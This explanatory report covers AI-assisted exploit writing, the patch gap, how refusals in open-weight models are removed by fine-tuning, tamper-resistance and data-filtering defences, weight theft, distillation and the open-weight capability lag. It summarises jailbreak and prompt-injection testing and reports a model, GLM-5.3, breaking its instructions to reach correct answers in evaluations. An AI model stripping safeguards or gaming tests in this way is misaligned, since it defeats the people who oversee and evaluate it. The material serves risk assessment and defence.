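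Other software makers are also fixing flaws faster. The head of the NCSC said in November that large companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the maintainers of the Linux kernel had patched more than a thousand in a month. Models can also find mistakes in how an organisation has set up its systems. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several models to examine a test version of their research platform. They found and fixed several problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

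Repairing a flaw is harder to automate than finding it. An agent can write a patch and test that the exploit no longer works and that the program still does its job, but the tests may not cover everything the program does. Anthropic acknowledged in March that it could not guarantee that patches which pass such tests are good enough to use immediately (The Hacker News, 2026). Maintainers, many of them volunteers, still have to read the patches, and they have less time for each report when a thousand arrive at once.

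### The patch gap

Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, because they can compare the old code with the new. They can then attack anyone who hasn't installed the update. The patch gap is the time between a flaw becoming known or fixable and the fix being installed. In the past, this gap was often tolerable because exploits took so long to write. In a 2020 analysis of 25 flaws exploited after disclosure, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of them.

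Xiao and colleagues measured how much time defenders have now. They chose 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so anyone could read each fix before users received it, and the median wait until release was 19 days. The researchers gave Mythos Preview the code change and copies of the program from before and after it. They removed Mozilla's test for the bug because it would have revealed too much.

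The model first had to prove that it had found the right flaw by crashing the old version but not the repaired one. It did this for 14 of the 18 patches, 13 of them within 40 minutes. It then had to turn the crash into an exploit that could read a secret file outside the program's reach. It succeeded for eight patches in a total of about 12 hours. The first exploit took just under an hour, and users would not have received that patch for another 18 days.

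Windows is a harder test because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code, so the model had to work from the finished program. The researchers used 21 patches for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system.

| Result for Mythos Preview | Firefox | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws it could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Working exploits | 8 | 8 |
| Time users typically wait for the fix | 19 days until release (median) | 7 days until 90% of devices in a managed fleet are offered it |

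The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. The model triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one rated "unlikely". Companies often use such ratings to decide which patches can wait, and the ratings are based on a human attacker with limited time.

The study has limits. The researchers tested Firefox's code engine on its own, so an attacker would also need a way out of the browser's sandbox. The Windows exploits only help someone who can already run programs on the machine. Anthropic sells the model, so it has some interest in making the model look powerful, although these results also make it look dangerous. The other Claude models in the study did much worse, with at most two Firefox exploits and no Windows ones. Attackers without a model as good as Mythos Preview would therefore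 have been far slower in June, but models have improved since then.

Mozilla has responded by releasing small updates roughly weekly instead of roughly monthly, which helps people whose browsers update automatically. But each published fix also gives attackers a clue to the flaw it repairs, which they can use against people who haven't yet updated. The huge number of repairs in 2026 made well-maintained software safer but probably left people who updated late more exposed for a while.

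### The case for attackers and the case for defenders

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks AI will favour attackers for now, and *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out his reasons. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when an exploit works, and its failures have little consequence. A defender's agent often can't tell whether it has succeeded, because a quiet network may be secure or may contain an undetected intruder. It also acts on systems that people are using, so if it blocks the wrong connection, it may shut down the business it is supposed to protect, and managers will want to know who approved the action.

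Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, likewise told Lake that AI makes old flaws easier to discover and exploit, while defence has not sped up. The claim about defence seems too strong, since Mozilla's sped up a great deal and the Internet Archive might have been offline for much longer without Claude. It is more plausible if Yang means the whole process, including testing and installing patches. He thinks the imbalance may be temporary, because AI might one day install urgent patches automatically without interrupting a website.

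Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, argues that AI favors defenders. In the past, an attacker could spend months looking for one flaw that the maintainers had missed. If a model can find nearly every flaw that a person could, and with little effort, the maintainers can remove them all first. "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively," he wrote (quoted in Willison, 2026). Defenders can also search their own code before release, when attackers can't see it, and one repair protects every user who installs it.

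The standard reply is that an attacker needs only one flaw. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and its maintainers fix 90 of them. If an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding each of the remaining ten, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. If the maintainers fix 99, that chance falls to 10 per cent. Fixing most of the flaws may therefore not stop a determined attacker, and much of the benefit comes from fixing the last few.

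The example assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If both use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, as Lorenc's team did with PHP. This helps maintainers who search first, since attackers will usually miss the same flaws they do. It hurts maintainers who search late, because several attackers may already have found the same flaws.

For maintained software, Holley's view of the long run seems more convincing to me than the claim that attackers will always win, but it depends on two conditions. First, maintainers need access to each new model at least as early as attackers do. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through AISI's hardest range and GPT-6 Astra always did, so a new model may find flaws in a program that the previous one missed. Second, programmers have to remove flaws at least as fast as they add them. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting critical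 parts in languages such as Rust, which rule out some common kinds of memory error. That would help against any model, but rewriting a large program takes years.

Many of this autumn's victims would still be exposed even if their software had no flaws, because the attacks the NCSC saw used forgotten keys and unprotected connections. Software makers can't fix these in an update, so the owner of each system has to find and correct them. The NCSC said that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, which is encouraging for organisations with the staff to follow it.

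The British government hopes automation can eventually fill some of the gap. It is building a system called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Computer Weekly describes a plan for "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend against them, possibly without human intervention. Chismon, whose agency is working on this, says such defences are not ready to rely on. He suggests starting with low-risk jobs, such as summarising reports about new threats for human analysts.

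### Hospitals and old equipment

Differences between organisations may matter more than the difference between attackers and defenders. Suppose that writing an exploit used to take 30 days after a fix appeared, and now takes one. The table shows how many days three hypothetical owners would be exposed.

| Owner | Days to install the fix | Days exposed before | Days exposed now |
|---|---|---|---|
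| Technology firm | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Ordinary company | 40 | 10 | 39 |
| Hospital with an old scanner | 400 | 370 | 399 |

The ordinary company and the hospital lose the same number of days to faster exploits, but the hospital's position hardly changes because it was already exposed for most of the year. The greater danger for the hospital is that exploits have become cheap. When each one took weeks of an expert's time, few attackers would have bothered to write one for an unusual medical device. Now that an exploit costs a few thousand dollars or less, many more targets are worth attacking.

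Hospitals were vulnerable to cyberattacks long before AI agents. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England, 59 days after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it used. There are often good reasons why old equipment is hard to update. Hospitals are reluctant to restart a ventilator to install a patch, for example. Xiao and colleagues mention medical devices and industrial control systems that can be updated only in fixed maintenance periods or only by the manufacturer, and systems whose owners have promised never to switch them off.

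Officials and AI companies expect these organisations to suffer. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) reports on an open letter with more than 100 signatories, which named hospitals among the organisations that could soon be at risk. The NCSC blames lingering weaknesses on years of underinvestment, or "tech on the cheap", and its *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. These are forecasts, and some signatories sell AI tools for security, but the forecasts rest on the well-documented fact that such organisations patch slowly.

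A hospital that can't patch a scanner can still keep it off the internet, separate it from the computers staff use for email, and watch for unusual traffic. These measures don't require a frontier model, but they do take staff time, and a small hospital may have two or three people looking after all of its computers.

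## Why is it hard to contain a model's capabilities once its weights are public?

Open-weight models helped make the cyberattacks of autumn 2026 cheap. Their developers could do very little about it, because most of a developer's controls work only while the developer alone runs the model.

### What a developer gives up

| Control | With a closed model | Once anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
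| Refuse | The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests and adds filters that check requests and answers | Users can remove the refusals with further training and simply leave out the filters |
| Monitor | The developer can scan use of its service for signs of misuse | The developer can't see what happens on other people's machines |
| Ban | The developer can check customers' identities and close accounts | Users don't need an account |
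| Patch | The developer can change the model for everyone at once | The developer can publish a better version, but users can keep the old one |
| Withdraw | The developer can switch the model off | The developer can delete only its own copies |

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If OpenAI found a similar fault in gpt-oss-120b, it could not replace the copies people had already downloaded.

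The controls on closed models often fail too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's refusals on many topics, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a company can block a jailbreak after finding it, so attackers have to keep looking for new ones, while someone who removes the refusals from a downloaded model has to do it only once.

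### Why publication is irreversible, and what still limits users

Anyone who downloads a model can copy it to other machines and post it elsewhere, and the developer has no technical way to disable those copies. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Switching to a stricter licence wouldn't help much, since criminals would ignore it.

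A developer can delay publishing a model's weights to allow time to find problems, but it cannot undo publication. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it planned to hold back the weights for about two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Casper and colleagues also discuss partial release, in which users run most of the model and the developer keeps the rest on its own server. This makes the model slower, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Another idea is to publish the model in encrypted form, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of weights, and GLM-5.3 has 753 billion.

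That size limits who can use the model in practice. At one byte per weight, GLM-5.3 fills about 750 gigabytes of memory. An Nvidia H200 data-centre chip holds 141 gigabytes, so the model needs at least six of them, and such chips usually come in servers of eight. If each chip rents for $5 an hour, the server costs $40 an hour. A ransomware gang can afford that, but a teenager experimenting at home probably can't for long. Smaller models need much less memory. For example, gpt-oss-120b runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip.

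Users who rent hardware also have to accept a hosting company's terms. A company that runs an open-weight model for its customers can monitor them and close their accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. But a customer who loses an account can try another host or buy the hardware. Websites that distribute models also have rules, but Casper and colleagues note that platforms such as Hugging Face struggle to find and remove every model that breaks them.

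Removing a model's safeguards takes some skill, but one expert can do it and share the result. Casper and colleagues say that people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Lack of skill still limits many attackers. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (June 2026), Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint said that much of the AI-written malware researchers had seen wasn't very good, and that most criminals lacked the skill to use AI on the scale they wanted.

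### Why late safeguards are shallow

Developers first pretrain a language model, by far the longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. To predict well, it has to pick up facts and skills from almost every field, including some dangerous ones. Developers then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but this mostly changes what the model does with its knowledge and leaves the knowledge itself in the weights. Someone who has the weights can therefore remove the refusals far more quickly than they could train a model to acquire the same knowledge from scratch.

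The way training works helps explain why a model's refusals are easy to remove. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the model's errors on the current examples. If small adjustments are enough to produce refusals, the errors almost disappear and the weights hardly change after that. Nothing in the process rewards removing the underlying knowledge, so someone who later trains the model on examples of compliance only has to reverse a small change.

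Researchers have also tried to erase the knowledge with methods called unlearning, but these usually fail in the same way. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude from earlier work that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a pretrained model has it. Researchers who invent such defences often report that the defences survive thousands of examples of training meant to defeat them. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, even the best held for only several hundred training steps.

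The broadest test is *TamperBench*, in which Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering and searched for the settings that did the most damage. They scored responses to harmful requests from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing answer. To rule out attacks that broke the model, they counted only those that cut its score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Every model reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack. Training on harmless material also weakened refusals, so a company that adapts a model for its own business could remove some safeguards by accident.

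Most of these models were small, with at most 8 billion weights, but two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion, were just as easy to alter. The scores measure how readily a model helps, not how dangerous it is, and a small model that never refuses may still contain too little knowledge to be of much use to a terrorist.

### Training models to resist tampering

One way to prepare a model for an attack is a method called TAR, in which the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's training and adjusts the weights so that the safeguards survive it. Other methods scramble the model's internal processing of harmful requests so that it can't produce a useful answer even if it doesn't refuse.

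So far the results are poor, and few developers would accept such a loss of accuracy for the protection these defences give. TAR lowered the worst-case score of one Llama model by 0.12, but the model's accuracy on the general knowledge test fell from about 45 per cent to 18 per cent before anyone attacked it. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but Hossain and colleagues found that the model also got more questions wrong. Two other defences cut the accuracy of Llama models to between 7 and 9 per cent, no better than guessing among the test's ten options, and attackers could still make the models comply.

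Some defences work against a weak attack. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 steps and made only 2 per cent of the training examples harmful, a tuned version of a defence called Booster cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. This might prevent some accidents, but a determined attacker would train for longer, and Booster made little difference under the full attack.

### Filtering the training data

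The other main approach is to stop the model from learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, without text related to biological weapons. They used harmless questions about topics such as virology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

Their system first searched every document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged. In the lighter version of the filter, a small AI model then checked flagged documents from the last part of training and kept those that seemed harmless. The stricter version removed every flagged document. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

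The filtered models were much harder to corrupt than models with late safeguards. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on the kind of text that had been filtered out, or about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). That is more than ten times what the late safeguards withstood. Training on unrelated text quickly defeated the late safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

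Rathi and Radford improved on this by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both methods worked better as models grew. This is encouraging because the models that matter most are far larger than any in these experiments.

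Later work suggests that filtering is less durable than it had seemed. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from protein sequences much as language models learn from text. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting how viral proteins behave. But further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, and the computing cost no more than about $80 even for the largest model. The researchers also estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. Ten thousand steps of further training used 300 million tokens, only about 0.06 per cent of the number O'Brien's models were originally trained on.

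The attacker also needs the right data, which may be the larger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues had a ready-made collection of about 24,000 biology documents, and Maiwald and colleagues point out that a suitable collection won't always be available. A trained biologist could probably assemble one for subjects covered in the open scientific literature. Filtering may therefore stop a novice who doesn't know what is missing, but not an expert, who needs the model's help less.

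An attacker can also supply the missing information in a prompt, without changing the weights. O'Brien's filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when the prompt included the relevant passage. A safeguard added later, which disrupts the model's processing of such passages, prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attack that combined further training with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person can find it without the model. This is only partly reassuring, because a model may be better than a novice at selecting and interpreting the information.

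Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make the effects of filtering last longer. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one that made their model worse at predicting medical text. A model with 1 billion weights trained this way needed 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. But that was still only 2.1 million tokens, or about 0.01 per cent of its original training. That figure is much lower than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well small models predicted medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues asked larger models factual questions.

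Filtering also requires labelling dangerous text accurately, which is hard in a huge collection. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative that trains the model to store dangerous knowledge in a particular set of weights, which the developer can delete before release. An earlier version of this method worked even when researchers had identified only half the harmful examples. A developer could also publish the reduced model and keep the complete one for trusted customers.

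Filtering a model's training data doesn't help much with hacking. A developer can try to leave out the specialised facts that dangerous biology partly depends on, but hacking depends on understanding how programs work and fail, and a model without that knowledge would be a poor programmer. Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive cybersecurity knowledge.

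### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't afford to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing harmful requests and others to perform as well as possible at biology or hacking. OpenAI did not release these versions.

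Gpt-oss's refusals were easy to remove, and the altered model refused nearly no unsafe requests while losing little general ability. Making it more skilled was harder. In OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models, by one point on one test and did worse on the others. In tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, the two were about equal. The altered model never beat o3 at hacking, and without hints it failed every attempt to break into a simulated network.

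OpenAI judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered gpt-oss did not reach that level. The researchers also found that other open-weight models already did about as well on most biology tests, so releasing gpt-oss would add little risk. They had not given those models the same hostile training, so if anything, the comparison exaggerated what gpt-oss added.

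The study also included a small test of filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data, but the model did as well on biology as a similar one without this change. O'Brien's results suggest that OpenAI may have removed too little.

The conclusion was reasonable for gpt-oss, but it is of little use in judging the open-weight models of 2026. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had overall abilities close to those of GPT-5.2, a closed model released eight months after o3. Two months later, GLM-5.3 scored 54 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. Open-weight models still trail the best closed ones, but o3's abilities are no longer a useful upper limit for the models an attacker can download.

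Wallace and colleagues expected this, warning that even small open-weight models might eventually reach the High level. They shared Bengio and colleagues' concern about risk building up over successive releases. Few developers seem to have followed their example of reporting tests of hostile training before release. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had done so.

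### What the US government found in GLM-5.2

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examines how well the model's safeguards work before anyone alters it.

Whether GLM-5.2 refused a request depended heavily on how obvious the harmful purpose was. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised aim, and the model refused most of them. Well-known jailbreaks did not help much and often made the answers less detailed. But the model never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten exploit-writing tasks. On sensitive biology questions, it answered more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models.

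The nonprofit SaferAI got a starker result. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. The two findings are compatible if SaferAI, like CAISI in its exploit tasks, didn't state a harmful purpose. Axios reports that hackers on Russian-language forums told each other much the same thing, and that claiming to be protecting a company was sometimes enough to avoid a refusal.

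CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on misuse because it tested only what people could get by prompting. Anyone who runs their own copy of GLM-5.2 can remove the refusals it does have, so better refusals would mainly deter casual users and customers of hosting companies that leave the refusals in place.

GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking may last longer than its refusals. None of the 31 publicly known prompt injection attacks that CAISI tried succeeded in hijacking the model when it worked as an agent. Users have good reason to keep this resistance because it protects them, but they may want to remove refusals, which protect other people from what users might do with the model.

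### Theft

Weights can be stolen even if a company never publishes them. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, counted 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from bribing employees to exploiting flaws in the software that runs the model. A thief would get everything that someone downloading public weights gets, and might also get a version that doesn't refuse requests, which the company uses for its own tests.

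Weights have leaked at least twice after developers shared them. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it publicly online. In early 2024 an employee of a Mistral customer leaked a model that Mistral had shared for early testing. Both leaks involved people outside the developer who had legitimate access, and neither model was the most capable of its time.

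Other known breaches did not expose model weights. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and read employees' discussions of the company's technology, but did not reach the systems where it builds its models. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. The files he took described the chips and software that Google uses to train AI, not the trained models.

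Bengio and colleagues' survey reported no confirmed theft of model weights, but this is weak evidence that none had happened, since a capable spy would try to leave no trace and a company might keep quiet about a theft it discovered. The size of the files helps defenders somewhat. Copying 750 gigabytes takes about 100 minutes at one gigabit per second, but if an alarm goes off whenever more than 10 gigabytes leaves the system in a day, a thief needs 75 days to do it unnoticed. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to limit the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights.

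### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. A company sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The company never sees the strong model's weights, and it doesn't have to copy that model's refusals.

Distillation clearly works when the model's owner allows it. DeepSeek used the outputs of its R1 model to train six smaller models, which became much better at mathematics and programming. It is much harder to establish how much companies have gained by distilling rivals' models without permission.

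Anthropic made the most detailed accusation in February 2026, saying that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, more than 3 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment. Earlier that month, OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to American lawmakers. DeepSeek responded to an earlier version of the charge in 2025, saying that it had not deliberately trained R1's base model on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages it used contained some AI-generated text.

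In June, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8". Z.ai, the model's developer, did not respond to Axios's request for comment. That doesn't confirm the claim, and similarities between models are poor evidence of distillation because models learn from many of the same web pages, some of which contain other models' answers.

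Anthropic's evidence is probably better, since it can see who used its service and how. But outsiders can't check those records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. Distillation probably can't explain everything. If each exchange contained 1,000 words, 16 million exchanges would total 16 billion words, whereas developers pretrain leading models on trillions. Distillation could still save a company a lot of work in the later stages of training, where good examples are scarce and expensive.

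### Independent rediscovery

A rival can sometimes reproduce a model's capabilities without access to its weights or outputs. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but revealed little about how it had trained the model. Four months later DeepSeek published R1, which performed about as well, and described its method. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Knowing that the approach worked may also have helped, because competitors can then focus their effort on it.

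GLM-5.3 may be a more worrying example. Z.ai made it by training GLM-5.2 further in the same way, on a larger and more varied set of practice tasks, some built by AI agents. Z.ai rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but its ability to exploit them grew faster than the company intended. If that skill tends to emerge as models get better at programming, other developers will produce models that have it without copying anyone.

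It is hard to tell from outside which route a company has taken, and it may have used several. If Graphistry is right about GLM-5.2, then GLM-5.3's capabilities come partly from American models and partly from Z.ai's own training. Better security at OpenAI or Anthropic would not have blocked either source. Stricter checks on customers might have slowed the distillation, but they would not have affected the practice tasks that Z.ai built.

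## How long do defenders have before open-weight models catch up?

Rivals eventually reproduce what a closed model can do, but even a few months' head start gives defenders time to find and fix flaws. The open-weight lag is the time between a capability appearing in closed models and appearing in open-weight ones. For hacking, most estimates from 2026 are between four and seven months. Defenders can use only part of that time, because they first need to get access to the closed model, then find the flaws, write the fixes and get people to install them.

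### Counting the months

Testers calculate the lag by giving open-weight and closed models the same tasks. They find the first closed model that scored as well as the best open-weight one and count the months between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* does this for GLM-5.2, which was released on 16 June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released on 5 February, so the lag was a little over four months. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, so the lag was just under seven months.

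Small differences in score can change the estimated lag a lot. Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On 7 April 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.1, which scored 149.9, almost exactly what OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored eight months earlier. Thirteen days later Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. An improvement of less than two points therefore cut the lag by three months, although the margin of error on each score spanned about ten points. Epoch AI's own average lag for early 2026 was four months, shorter than either of these, so the estimate also depends on which models researchers include and what they count as catching up.

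When closed models improve quickly, a lag of a few months is enough to leave open-weight models far less capable. In July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. It scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

Lag estimates also show how long ago closed models could first do what open-weight models can do now. Defenders would rather know when open-weight models will match today's best closed ones, which nobody can measure until it happens. AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

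### What distorts the estimates

Public tests probably make the lag look too short. A comparison across 17 benchmarks found open-weight models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Some developers may have trained their models on the public questions or very similar ones. Part of the difference could also come from badly configured hosting, which can make a model perform worse than it should. Researchers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies in private tests to keep the questions secret.

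CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Z.ai had said the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in other programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 per cent. The gap was smaller on a well-known public test of fixing software, where GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 87 per cent.

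Secrecy may not be the whole explanation, because harder tests also produce wider gaps between models' scores. On ExploitBench, a public but difficult test, GLM-5.2 scored 21 and Opus 4.8 scored 38. Both scored about 91 on a graduate-level science test that leading models have nearly mastered, so an estimate based on that test alone would show almost no lag.

A developer can also train a model for a type of test without seeing the questions. A model that practises hacking tasks may really become better at hacking, but its score is then a poor measure of its other abilities. Some models do cheat, however. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular. GLM-5.3 succeeded at multistage attacks, but in separate evaluations it broke its instructions to get the right answers, so a tester who checked only the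 answers would have overrated it.

Limits on computing can instead make the lag look longer than it is. AISI allowed each model the same amount of text, regardless of price. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker with $12.50 could run DeepSeek's model more than 40 times. Repeated attempts are especially useful in hacking, so the lag may be shorter than AISI's figure for attackers on a fixed budget. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

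The measured lag also depends on the starting date. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it in April 2025, so counting from the announcement adds four months to the lag of any open-weight model that later matched it. Defenders' preparation time is better measured from the date they get access, because they can do little with a model before then. A measure of how far ahead closed developers are should start earlier and include models they haven't released.

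### Comparing the estimates

Two later estimates cover newer open-weight models. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Lee and Barry (2026) used a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only hacking. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on that index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared a newer Moonshot model with Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so the lag is about five months. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed an attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version,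 Kimi succeeded once, and Mythos 5 came close but never finished.

There were too few attempts to show which model is better, but the results suggest that the two are similar. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42. The networks had no human defenders. Neither model solved Zero Energy, the hardest range, which two newer OpenAI models had already solved. AISI points out that Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model.

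AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot said it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive abilities before publishing the weights. The model still matched the best closed models of June, including Mythos 5, and refused none of AISI's tasks. It might have done even better without the reduction.

The table lists these estimates beside the earlier ones. CAISI named the closed models that GLM-5.2 resembled, and the number of months is the gap between their release dates and GLM-5.2's.

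| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
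| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

The 2026 estimates for hacking agree fairly well, given that the three organisations used different methods. CAISI estimates a longer lag in general ability than Epoch AI does, perhaps because CAISI studied a single model and included a private test, while Epoch averaged over several months of releases.

It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's estimate fell from six to ten months to four to seven, but the two ranges overlap and each depends on a handful of models. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in general ability rose slightly. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Open-weight models may be catching up in hacking while falling further behind in other areas, which would be bad for defenders, but the evidence is limited.

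Epoch AI's four-month figure is also becoming outdated. The best closed model in its May data scored about 159, and by November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI's only newer estimate outside hacking covers a narrow skill, reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months in a September test of this skill, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

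### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that, according to the company, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It came third on ExploitBench, behind those two models. Z.ai also said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws in real software, including over 1,000 of critical or high severity.

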